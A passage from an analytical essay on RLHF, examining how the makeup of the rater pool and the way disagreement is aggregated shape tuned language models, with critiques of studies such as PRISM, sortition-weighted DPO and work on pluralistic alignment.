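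Changing how preferences are combined can matter a great deal for the worst-off, even when the raters stay the same. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximized average welfare on the condition that nobody fell below a chosen minimum. This is equivalent to maximizing a weighted average that gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Setting the minimum as high as possible reproduces the goal of MaxMin-RLHF. In the Community Alignment data, the minimum removed the worst losses, but average welfare fell as the team raised it, and a few people with unusual preferences accounted for most of that decline. The team applied formulas to recorded choices and did not tune a language model, so the size of the effect in a tuned model is unknown.

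### When disagreement is noise

Like the average score that Shirali and colleagues prefer, the utilitarian optimum gives less influence to people who choose inconsistently. That makes sense if they are nearly indifferent, but less sense if they care and find the questions confusing. More generally, rules that preserve disagreement are worth their drawbacks only if the disagreement reflects what people want.

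*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper for ICML 2026, gives reasons to doubt that ratings reflect what raters actually prefer. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings by people from 75 countries, one rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 100 raters scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. In 17% of cases where the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one version of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another.

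Random answers pull the recorded split toward 50–50. If a fifth of all judgments were coin flips, a 10% minority would appear to be 18%. A reward model trained on every label would then overestimate the minority's size, and majority-vote labeling would remove some of the error.

The same paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The team grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. To measure each rater's consistency, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores. They split the raters at the median ratio into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters from the full pool and from each half, and called the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it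 above 50. Compared with the full pool, the label changed for 17 prompts with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half.

This is weak evidence that the excluded raters were answering at random. The ratio doesn't compare repeated judgments of the same item. A careful rater who considers some privacy prompts harmless and others dangerous will have high variance within that theme and may count as inconsistent, while someone who gives every privacy prompt an 80 will look consistent. According to the abstract, filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but that is the difference between the two halves. Removing one half would shift the overall average by roughly half as much.

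Filtering also makes the pool stricter, because the less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings. Age, race, politics and other traits barely predicted consistency, so the filtered pool could have nearly the same demographic makeup as the original but different views. A developer who treats the filter as quality control could remove raters with minority preferences without noticing.

Repeating questions separates noise from dissent more reliably. If a rater picks the long necklace answer every time a similar pair comes up, the choice probably reflects a real taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, which would raise labeling costs by about the same percentage. Repetition won't catch a rater who consistently misunderstands the instructions.

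Majority voting doesn't correct errors that raters share. The majority of five raters is right 94% of the time if each independently has an 80% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time if a shared misunderstanding lowers that chance to 40%. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations where most human raters and most of three language models disagreed about a user's intent. It found that the human raters made two systematic mistakes, one of which was flagging things that sounded harmful, such as political criticism of public figures, without applying the written definitions.

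### What raters are for

Political criticism is a mistaken label only if the rater's job is to apply someone else's definition. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension role, they apply the developer's standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. In the evidence role, their answers help the developer learn a fact or what a population thinks. In the authority role, they decide on the public's behalf how the model should behave. The roles have different implications for labels and recruitment.

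| Role | Is a majority label appropriate? | Who should the raters be? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Usually | People who judge as the developer would |
| Evidence about facts | Usually | People with relevant knowledge or experience |
| Evidence about a population's preferences | No, the developer should keep the shares | A representative pool, or people who know the population's views well |
| Authority | It depends on what is fair | A randomly chosen, representative pool |

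A majority label on a question of fact relies on the same reasoning as the 94% figure above, so it works only if raters are usually right and don't share the same errors. When the goal is to measure a population's preferences, the developer wants to know how raters split.

Whether raters have the authority to decide is harder to settle. Coyne notes that majority rule is a common way to resolve disputes, and that people who lose one vote have more reason to accept the result if they can win others. This argument is weaker for people who lose repeatedly on the same issue. For example, a minority who prefer long answers would lose on almost every prompt where length decides the choice. Coyne also argues that being hired does not by itself give raters authority. Their claim to it depends on being a random or representative sample, and on the developer agreeing to be bound by their decisions.

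One pair of responses can involve several of these roles. Raters might check whether an answer contains an error, whether it follows company policy and whether people like its style. Coyne recommends collecting these judgments separately and treating each according to its purpose. A developer could then use majority labels for errors and keep the full distribution of ratings for style. Instructions often leave the role unclear. For example, OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but didn't make clear whose standard of harm to use. Some disagreement may come from raters answering different questions.

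### What a fixed pool leaves untested

None of these experiments varied the groups' shares of the rater pool, so they can't show how much pool composition matters. *Hidden Consensus* argues that a larger or more diverse sample would not solve the problem it describes, but it did not test one. It also assigned participants to prompts at random, so some may have judged questions about customs outside their own region.

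The welfare comparison has the same limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that RLHF already sets each person's influence through who enters the labeling pool. Their utilitarian optimum is the best result for the 2,387 people they kept, who had each made at least 20 choices. A community missing from that group has no weight in the optimum, and the guaranteed minimum does not cover it. A different pool could change both the model's behavior and the benchmark used to measure the 26.0% loss.

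## Experiments that keep the method and change the raters

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) outline a direct test of the composition claim in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. A researcher could, for example, train models on feedback from 100 American men and measure how well the models serve American women. Training models was beyond the scope of their paper, so they ran a simpler version in which panels of raters choose among existing models.

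### Panels that choose a finished model

PRISM contains conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. It includes US and UK samples of roughly 300 people each, recruited to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Participants start each conversation on a subject they choose, see responses from up to four models and score each response from 1 to 100.

Kirk and colleagues imagined a panel that gives everyone the model its members rated highest on average. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people at random from each country's representative sample. They also drew panels of 100 from men only, from white people only and from people aged 45 and over. After each draw, they measured how the country's whole sample, people who aren't men, people who aren't white and people under 45 each rated the chosen model.

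The results mostly favor the composition claim. Larger representative panels chose better models for the US sample than smaller ones did. Panels of 100 men chose worse models for that sample than representative panels of 100 people did, and panels from a single group tended to serve people outside that group less well.

White panels were an exception. Panels of 100 white participants appeared to serve the US sample as a whole better than panels of 100 representative participants. They were at least as likely to reach any given average rating. However, people who aren't white did worse.

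Kirk and colleagues don't explain this result, but a simple example shows how it can arise. Suppose 70% of a population is white and rates model X 3 points above model Y on average, while the other 30% rates Y 3 points above X. Overall, X leads by 1.2 points. If the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 20 points within each group, a representative panel of 100 picks X about 72% of the time, and a white panel of 100 picks it about 93% of the time. White panels raise the population's average rating because they choose the majority's favorite more reliably.

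In this example, the minority does better under the representative panel only because a panel of 100 often makes mistakes. A representative panel of 1,000 would pick X about 97% of the time, leaving the minority worse off than the white panel of 100 did. Choosing the model with the highest average rating does not help the minority once the panel is large enough to measure the averages accurately. The US result therefore shows that excluding a group can harm it, but does not show that including it in proportion is enough to protect it.

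No single model could have pleased most people. Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's top choice in only 45% of the comparisons that included it, against at most three other models.

No model was trained on the panels' ratings, so the experiment can't show how a model's behavior responds to different raters. It also can't separate raters' tastes from their topics, because people chose their own subjects and a panel may have favored a model for being good at what that panel talked about. Kirk and colleagues add that samples of this size may be unrepresentative on traits they did not measure. The results were similar in the UK, and also when they used people's top choices instead of ratings.

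### One representative panel against the whole pool

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, trained models using the PRISM ratings. Sortition is selection by lottery, which organizers of citizens' assemblies use to choose members.

The panel had to meet quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its share of US adults, so a category with 20% of adults needed 18% to 22% of the seats. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 people. Because each quota covered only one trait, a panel could have the right numbers of women and Black members but the wrong number of Black women.

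Many panels meet the quotas. The LEXIMIN algorithm sets the probability of drawing each one. It makes the lowest selection chance of any rater as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Raters with identical traits get identical chances.

Sana and colleagues used this lottery to train two models. The panel model was trained only on comparisons from the members of one drawn panel. The reweighted model used comparisons from all 1,394 raters, with each rater weighted by their chance of selection. They compared these with a full-pool model, trained on everyone's comparisons without weights, and a US-subset model, trained on comparisons from 230 raters in PRISM's representative US sample.

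They turned the ratings into comparisons by pairing any two responses in the same turn that had different scores. They then ran DPO on the untuned base versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and two smaller Llama 3.2 models.

The test used 75 principles from a separate project by Huang and colleagues, in which about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on rules for AI. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in all, and every model answered them. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question, and repeated this five times with the answers in a different order.

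The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The score is the average number of rivals, out of four, that a model beat. The author calculated the number of passes through the data.

| Model | Raters | Training pairs | Passes through the data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| US subset | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Reweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
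| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| Untuned base | – | – | – | 1.49 |

The panel model beat the full-pool model in 61.8% of head-to-head comparisons (95% interval 60.2 to 63.4). The reweighted model beat the full-pool model in 52.0% (50.6 to 53.4). Sana and colleagues conclude that collecting preferences from a demographically representative group makes models better reflect the public's values.

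### Why demographic targets cannot explain the larger figure

The panel model and the reweighted model have the same demographic targets. Let L(i) be the average DPO loss on rater i's comparisons, and q(i) the chance that the lottery selects rater i. The panel model minimizes

(1/145) × sum of L(i) over the 145 panelists.

Averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, this equals

(1/145) × sum of q(i) × L(i) over all 1,394 raters,

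because rater i appears in a fraction q(i) of the draws. The reweighted model minimizes this second expression, so the two schemes have the same expected objective. This is a version of the equivalence between recruiting more of a group and weighting its judgments.

If meeting the demographic targets had produced the panel model's 61.8%, the reweighted model should have come close to that figure. It reached 52.0%, where 50% is an even contest. The two models had the same expected objective, but their results could still differ because any one panel is a noisy version of the average. Ordinarily, though, that noise would hurt the panel model, which had a tenth of the data.

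A simulation suggests that reweighting can work almost as well as balanced recruitment. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated a population in which half the people were more likely than average to call a tweet offensive and half were less likely. They trained classifiers on balanced pools of annotators, on pools with too few of the more sensitive half, and on a skewed pool in which they copied that half's annotations until both halves were equally represented.

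The classifier trained on copies estimated the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as accurately as the one trained on the balanced pool. Classifiers trained on skewed pools did worse, and their errors grew as the two halves' ratings diverged. Yes-or-no accuracy hardly changed, because a skewed pool can shift the estimated share by several points without changing the verdict. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying helped only on tweets that split people almost evenly. Eckman and colleagues scored the classifiers against the whole population, so they did not measure how well the classifiers did for each half.

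Sana and colleagues also found that the panel model beat the US-subset model in 57.6% of comparisons. They suggest that LEXIMIN may cover scarce groups better than PRISM's fixed sample, or that giving similar people equal chances of selection may reduce the influence of unusual individuals. But the reweighted model uses the same chances and ranked below the US-subset model, so something other than the lottery's fairness must have contributed to the panel model's lead.

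### What else differed between the models

One possible explanation is chance in who was selected for the panel. Sana and colleagues trained on a single panel, and Kirk and colleagues had already found that rankings of the top ten models were very noisy when they came from random samples of 100 PRISM participants. If 40% of the target population holds a preference unrelated to the quotas, about 95% of panels of 145 would have between 32% and 48% of members who hold it. With k = 10, the value Sana and colleagues used for tuning, a response with 40% support in theory appears 1.7% of the time, as in the necklace example, but one with 48% support appears 31% of the time. Another panel could have produced a noticeably better or worse model.

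The reported intervals don't cover this uncertainty because they reflect variation in the judge's rankings, not in panels or training runs. The models ranked in the same order at all three Llama sizes, which gives some support to the reweighted model's small lead. It is weaker evidence about the panel model if every size was trained on the same draw.

Repetition may also explain the ranking in the table. Every model received 3,538 updates, enough for two passes through the full dataset, so training on only 5,737 pairs meant reusing each pair about 20 times. Models trained with more passes through their data ranked higher, with the panel model first and the US-subset model second. More repetition may have taught a base model to answer questions more like an assistant, which could raise its score on almost any principle. Three datasets are too few to establish this, but repetition fits the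 ranking at least as well as demographic representativeness does.

Sana and colleagues partly addressed this concern by measuring how far training had moved each model's parameters from their starting values. The panel model had moved 15% further than the full-pool model, so they retrained it with 2,200 updates, which made the distances equal. The ranking stayed the same, and the panel model's lead over the full-pool model fell only from 0.53 to 0.50 on the table's scale. The US-subset model had originally moved furthest and still came second, so the distance moved is a poor explanation for the ranking.

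The check doesn't rule out repetition, because with 2,200 updates the panel model still saw each pair about 12 times. Two models can also move the same distance in different directions. A stronger control, which the published comparison lacks, would be several models trained on 145 raters chosen at random from PRISM, with the same number of updates. If those models also beat the full-pool model about 60% of the time, demographic quotas would explain little of the panel model's advantage.

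The 52.0% result is better evidence about the demographic targets because the two models share the same raters, pairs and number of updates. But the models also differ in how they weight raters who supplied more pairs. In the full-pool model, someone who supplied 80 pairs counts twice as much as someone who supplied 40. The panel and reweighted schemes divide each rater's loss by that rater's number of pairs, so both people count equally before any demographic weight applies. Part of the 2-point lead may come from this equal weighting. A full-pool model with equal weight per rater and no demographic weights would separate the two effects.

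A technical choice could instead have made the demographic effect look too small. At each update, the training code divides by the total weight of the pairs in the current batch. With one pair per batch, the weights would cancel. The full dataset works out to roughly 33 pairs per update, which would weaken the weights only slightly unless a few raters had very large ones. If the code normalized within the smaller batches that fit on the processor, the weights could be weakened more.

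The judge's mild bias toward longer answers adds some uncertainty. Across all pairs, the longer answer won 53.7% of the time. Sana and colleagues reasonably conclude that this bias is too small to explain the main ranking, and it could hardly account for the panel model's lead. But the reweighted model's lead is small enough that a slight difference in typical length could matter.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of the 145 panelists took part through PRISM's US study, while 27 came from the UK and the rest from elsewhere. A married Christian woman of 50 in Poland could fill the same seat as one in Ohio. The panel approximated the US population on seven traits, but not on nationality or values that vary with it. Sana and colleagues accepted this because a US-only pool would have been smaller, and they recommend strictly American panels when enough data exist.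 Because the share of Americans was low, it is harder to attribute the panel model's win over the US-subset model to better representation of the US public.

None of these results shows whether minorities did better. The study reports one score for each model, based on principles drawn from a public vote. A model could raise that score by following widely shared views more closely, even if it served people with unusual views worse. The training method also stayed the same, so strong tuning could still suppress a minority's preference even with a perfectly representative panel.

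### Results for the groups themselves

PRISM records who made each judgment, so researchers can measure how well a tuned model matches each group's choices. *MixDPO* (2026) did this for raters with different levels of education. It tuned a small Llama model with ordinary DPO and measured the preference margin, which is how strongly the model favors the response a rater chose over the one they rejected. Education groups that supplied fewer comparisons tended to have below-average margins in both PRISM and the Community Alignment data.

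This shortfall is easier to see in an average that counts every group equally than in one that counts every comparison equally, because the groups with the smallest margins also contribute the fewest comparisons. The difference between groups is consistent with the composition claim but doesn't test it, since the groups' shares never changed. Less common groups might instead have smaller margins because their choices are harder to predict.

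*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes training two existing reward models further on PRISM comparisons from a single country. The researchers repeated this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, and tested each resulting model on raters from the same country who were left out of its training data.

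Using only a country's own raters raised average accuracy from 58.55% to 62.12% for a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Mexico gained most, from 51.64% to 60.93%, while South Africa lost about 2 points. For the larger Tülu 3 reward model, average accuracy barely rose, from 62.55% to 62.86%. Most countries saw little benefit, and South Africa and Australia both lost accuracy.

Oh and colleagues also looked at comparisons where a country's raters had disagreed with the original OpenAssistant model. The retrained version got 27% of these right. Across all comparisons, about 11 in every 100 changed from wrong to right and about 8 changed from right to wrong (author's calculation), so the net gain was much smaller than the number of changes. Some of the disagreements are probably rating errors that no reward model could predict.

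Even the gains may not reflect national preferences. The original OpenAssistant model was trained on other data, so further training on PRISM could have adapted it to PRISM's subjects and short responses, regardless of the raters' country. Retraining on an equal number of comparisons from other countries would test this, but the study doesn't report doing so. The test groups may also have been very small, because countries qualified with as few as 21 participants and only 15% of each country's participants went into the test set. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as one group can hide the minorities within it.

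The proposed method gives less weight to comparisons where a country's raters most strongly contradict the original reward model, to avoid learning extreme or mistaken preferences. This could also reduce the influence of the preferences that most distinguish that country from everyone else. The original model's bias would then partly determine which preferences count as extreme.

*Whose Preferences?* (2024) trained classifiers on fairness judgments from separate demographic groups and tested each on the judgments of different groups. Classifiers trained on judgments from different genders, races and age groups differed in accuracy by more than chance would explain, so the choice of raters affected the result. But the differences followed no clear direction. Judgments by women, white people, people over 38 and political independents seemed easier to predict than others, possibly regardless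 of which group supplied the training data.

Some groups may be easier to predict than others, so a gap between groups under one pool of raters doesn't show that the pool caused it. To test that, a researcher has to compare the same group's results under different pools and keep the amount of data equal, so that the effect of more data isn't mistaken for the effect of a better mix of raters. Among studies that tune language models, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* comes closer to this design because its group models learned from balanced subsets of the feedback.

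## One study that varies both raters and disagreement handling

Dalia Ali, Dora Zhao, Allison Koenecke and Orestis Papakyriakopoulos tested both explanations on one set of real ratings in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They varied who supplied the ratings in one experiment and how they handled disagreement in another. Changing how they handled disagreement affected how toxic the tuned models were more than changing the raters did. This doesn't show that aggregation matters more than the choice of raters, mainly because the experiments didn't measure how much influence minorities had.

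### The ratings and the tuned models

The team recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality. The ratings covered 1,761 prompt-response pairs, with about 3.1 raters per pair.

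All the prompts concerned gender, and many came from test sets designed to provoke harmful or biased answers. The responses came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, an open model without safety filtering. To get a range of views, the team sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or a promoter of equality. Participants received their five responses at random from the same set, so differences between groups can't come from participants choosing different subjects, as they can in PRISM.

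Raters gave different answers about 85.3% of the time. This includes any difference on the scale, even between "agree" and "strongly agree", so raters held opposite views less often than that.

The tuning experiments used only the ratings for toxicity (rude, disrespectful or threatening language, or attacks on a group) and emotional awareness (recognizing and considering the user's emotions). Most of the experiments used DPO, which trains on pairs of responses. Participants had rated responses one at a time, so the team built pairs from the ratings, treating the better-rated response as preferred.

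The team tuned seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all with their safety restrictions already removed. GPT-4o-mini then scored their answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its scores about 85% of the time. The results below are averages across the seven models.

### Changing the raters

For each comparison, the team tuned one set of models on one group's ratings and another set on an equal number of ratings from a second group. It kept every individual rating. The last column of the table (author's calculation) shows the maximum number of ratings the smaller group could have supplied.

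| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference between the tuned models | Ratings per group, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 1,040 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 690 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 2,550 |

All three differences were statistically significant. They support the composition claim in one respect, since the models behaved differently when the raters changed but the method and number of ratings did not. This comparison is cleaner than the sortition study's, where the panel model was trained for far more passes over its data than the full-pool model.

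The toxicity difference is small, but so is the gender difference in ratings behind it. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* reports that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, so if half of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would (author's calculation). Raters of the same gender also disagreed a great deal with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.38 within each gender. Separate pools of strict and lenient raters, chosen without regard to gender, might have produced a much larger toxicity difference.

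The results for emotional awareness are harder to interpret. Black participants tended to rate responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, as did conservatives compared with liberals. Yet the models tuned on ratings from Black or conservative participants received lower scores for emotional awareness. These groups may value something in a response that GPT-4o-mini doesn't score as emotional awareness. Generous raters may also have given more responses the same high rating, which would have produced more ties and fewer usable pairs for DPO, even though each group supplied the same number of ratings.

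The team describes the higher scores as improvements, which assumes GPT-4o-mini applies the right standard. The team did not ask Black or conservative participants to judge the tuned models. A model tuned on Black participants' ratings might seem more emotionally aware to Black users even if GPT-4o-mini gives it a lower score for emotional awareness.

Another sample of raters could also give different results. Using seven models guards against a finding that holds for only one of them, but all seven were trained on the same people's ratings. The Black group had at most 138 members, who each rated five responses.

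### Changing how disagreement is handled

To compare ways of handling disagreement, the team prepared the whole pool's toxicity ratings in five ways. The first kept every rating. The second averaged the ratings of each response and rounded to the nearest point on the scale. The third, majority vote, used the most common rating and broke ties at random. The fourth picked one rating at random, and the fifth kept only the responses on which all raters agreed.

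The supplement doesn't give the number of training examples for each method, except to say that full consensus left fewer. The middle column therefore contains the author's estimates, based on the number of ratings, the number of responses and the 85% disagreement rate. These estimates count labels, and the number of pairs that DPO could form from those labels may differ.

| Method | Labels available (estimate) | Change in toxicity from the untuned model |
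|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One random rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The gap between these two methods is 0.084, more than twice the 0.035 gap between models tuned on women's and men's ratings. The gap between keeping all ratings and requiring full consensus is 0.203, nearly six times that 0.035 gap. The team says technical choices had stronger effects than demographic ones.

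### Lower toxicity is not minority influence

Giving dissenters more influence can raise or lower a response's toxicity rating. Suppose two of three raters strongly disagree that a response is toxic (1 on the scale) and the third agrees that it is (4). Majority voting gives a rating of 1 and averaging gives 2, so counting the dissenter raises the rating. If two raters strongly agree that a response is toxic (5) and the third disagrees (2), majority voting gives 5 and averaging gives 4, so counting the dissenter lowers it. A method that gave minorities more influence would therefore lower a model's toxicity only where the minority was stricter than the majority.

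The training method, which is separate from how disagreement is handled, also had a large effect on toxicity. The team compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model generate several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. Both used combined ratings for toxicity and emotional awareness, without merging labels. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. This 0.139 gap is larger than the gap between keeping all ratings and majority voting.

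Tuning on emotional awareness alone reduced toxicity by about 0.146 (author's calculation from the reported differences). This matches the reduction from tuning on one random toxicity rating per response, even though the emotional-awareness model was not trained on any toxicity ratings. Much of the reduction may therefore come from teaching an unrestricted model to prefer more considerate answers, and anything that makes this training more effective will increase the reduction.

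One such factor is the amount of data. Keeping all ratings gave the model about three times as many labels as majority voting did, and about 20 times as many as full consensus. Full consensus, a strict version of Zhang and colleagues' suggestion to remove split pairs, discarded roughly 85% of the responses. It may have done poorly only because 260 examples are too few.

The team's experiment with rating scales also suggests that losing information weakens the training. Merging the five points into three lowered the toxicity reduction from 0.242 to 0.225. Using only "agree" and "disagree", and dropping neutral ratings, lowered it to 0.198. Neither step changed who the raters were or resolved disagreements between them.

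The amount of data can't explain the whole pattern, because averaging and majority voting both left one label per response, yet averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting did. This is better evidence that the handling method itself matters, but it still concerns toxicity. The comparison with the 0.035 gender gap also depends on which groups and methods the team chose.

Replacing an all-male pool with an all-female one changed average toxicity by only 0.035, so developers who correct a modest gender imbalance would probably change the average very little on prompts like these. Toxicity may still change more on individual prompts, and people may care most about the answers to a few disputed ones.

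The team generated the test answers with a setting that makes a model give the same answer every time it receives a given prompt, which also makes minority influence hard to see. The test is repeatable, but a model that would normally give a minority's preferred answer 40% of the time might never give it under this setting. Measuring the frequency ratio, which compares how often a model gives an answer with how many people want it, requires repeated random samples.

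### Why averaging did well

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, averaging the ratings achieved about 95% of the toxicity reduction that came from keeping every rating. Averaging removes information about disagreement, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 produce the same label as three ratings of 3. That information therefore added little to the reduction in toxicity, although the paper concludes that disagreement carries a meaningful signal and that suppressing it weakens the training.

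The results fit a simpler explanation: raters mostly share a view of how toxic a response is, and each rating is a noisy measurement of that view. Averaging several ratings removes some of the noise. If we treat an alpha of 0.38 as the reliability of one rating, a standard formula from psychological testing gives a correlation with the shared view of about 0.62 for a single rating and about 0.80 for an average of three (author's calculation). Keeping every rating lets the model average them during training. Picking one rating at random keeps all of that rating's noise, and requiring full consensus leaves very little data. The noise explanation therefore predicts roughly the order the team found. Stable personal differences in strictness could produce a similar order, however, so the results don't prove that the disagreement was noise.

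Majority voting did only 0.012 better than choosing a random rating. With three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no majority. If the raters answer 1, 3 and 4, each rating has one vote, so majority voting also picks one at random. It does the same when only two people rated the response and they disagreed. When all the raters agree, both methods give the same label.

With three raters, a majority vote has an advantage over a random rating only when exactly two raters agree, and even then the random rating matches the majority two-thirds of the time. If every response had three raters and every disagreement were a two-to-one split, a random rating would differ from the majority label for about 28% of responses (author's calculation). The true figure is probably lower, since some disagreements had no majority. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about majority voting among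 larger panels or between two options, where a vote has a clear winner more often. It's also a poor test of the result that majority labels produce a Copeland ranking, because that result assumes each vote reveals the population's majority.

The success of averaging is evidence against the blanket claim that it erases minorities. The position paper for personalized preferences makes that claim about both averaging and majority voting. But in the earlier example, the lone rater who found a response toxic moved the averaged label from 1 to 2 without changing the majority label. An average of ratings can also reflect how strongly people feel, which helps a minority with more at stake, like the low-income students in the Pell Grant example.

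This protection has limits. If nine people rate a response 1 and one person rates it 5, the average of 1.4 rounds to 1, so the label doesn't reflect the dissent. A five-point scale also caps how much a strong feeling can count. Suppose every student rates the ordinary content 3, while 80% rate the aid information 2 and the low-income 20% rate it 5. The aid information averages 2.6, so it still ranks below the ordinary content, although it would do more good overall. And because an averaged label doesn't record disagreement, a model can't learn from it to sometimes give different answers.

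### Two factors that the team never combined

Each experiment in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* varied either demographic composition or technical design, although the paper describes varying them jointly. The team kept all ratings when comparing groups of raters and used the whole pool when comparing ways of handling disagreement. The study therefore can't show whether the choice of raters matters more under majority voting, or whether the handling method matters more when the pool is skewed.

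Majority voting can strengthen or weaken the effect of changing the rater pool, depending on a group's starting share, so the effects of the two factors don't necessarily add up. Suppose everyone in one group prefers long answers and everyone else prefers short ones. If the group grows from 20% to 50% of the pool, the share of individual judgments that favor long answers rises by 30 percentage points. With a majority vote among three randomly chosen raters, the share of labels that favor long answers rises from about 10% to 50%, or 40 points. If the group grows only from 10% to 20%, individual judgments shift by 10 points but majority labels shift by less than 8 (author's calculation).

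The pool was also unrepresentative. About 54% of participants called themselves liberal or rather liberal, and 19% conservative or rather conservative. In *Data Curation for Pluralistic Alignment*, an earlier workshop paper on the same dataset, Ali, Kocak and colleagues list demographic imbalances among the dataset's problems. Comparing the handling methods therefore can't test whether majority dominance persists in a representative pool, which is the aggregation claim's main prediction.

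A crossed experiment could use the same kind of data. A team could build one pool that is 20% conservative and another that is 50% conservative, then tune two models on each pool, one with all ratings kept and one with majority voting. All four models would need the same number of training pairs. Conservatives and liberals who had not supplied any ratings would then judge repeated random samples of each model's answers, and the team would measure how often each group got a response it wanted. If moving from the first pool to the second helped conservatives more under one method than under the other, the two factors would interact, and a single figure for the importance of either would be misleading.

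## What released models show, and other causes of uniform behavior

Released models can show whether users get majority-dominated behavior, but not which training step caused it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by a team based mainly at Meta, compared the answers of 21 language models with the choices of 15,000 people, the largest such comparison.

### Do released models follow majorities?

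The polling firm YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast, and picked one of four responses. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The others were a balanced response and two that leaned toward opposite ends of a value dimension. For 70% of the prompts, that dimension was either traditional versus secular-rational values or survival versus self-expression values. Survival values stress economic and physical security, while self-expression values stress autonomy and tolerance.

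The team scored each choice as 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for the opposite pole, then averaged each person's scores. GPT-4o scored the models' own answers on the same scale. In English, nearly all the models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, landed on the secular-rational and self-expression side. People's scores centered on "balanced", and only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions.

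Those figures, which suggest that the models are uniform without following the majority, leave out every choice of the default Llama answer. People picked that answer 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. A model that always gave this kind of answer would follow the majority in the US, failing the other 39% of choices, but in India it would fail 65%. People may also have picked the default for its style, because the team had prompted Llama to display particular values in the other responses.

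Leaving out the default also makes people look more varied than they are. An American participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions and chose the default on most of them, which left two or three usable choices per dimension. Even if everyone had picked at random among the other three responses, scores based on so few choices would have a standard deviation of about 0.25 (author's calculation). Each model's score averages many more answers, so the models' scores vary much less by chance.

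*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and models' choices in 2,262 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. For each dilemma, the team asked ten people to choose and sampled 20 answers from each of 25 models. Where people split evenly, a model gave its more common recommendation over 91% of the time on average. When the team took one answer from each of ten models from different families, over 83% of those answers favored the same action. In ten coin flips, the more common side would come up about 62% of the time on average, because the flips usually don't split five to five.

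An even split has no majority to follow, so something else must make the models favor one side. Strong tuning could then amplify a slight preference, as in preference collapse. At k = 10 and even starting odds, a score gap equivalent to a 56–44 split makes a model give one answer 91% of the time. A slight reward-model error that produced this gap would have the same effect as a real 56–44 majority.

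The models also went against clear majorities. Where eight in ten people agreed, even large models recommended the opposite action in roughly 15% to 20% of cases. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a discounted trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people advised waiting, but Grok 4 advised booking. The models were told to commit to one action in these tests, so their ordinary answers may present both sides more often.

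### When raters never see the response they want

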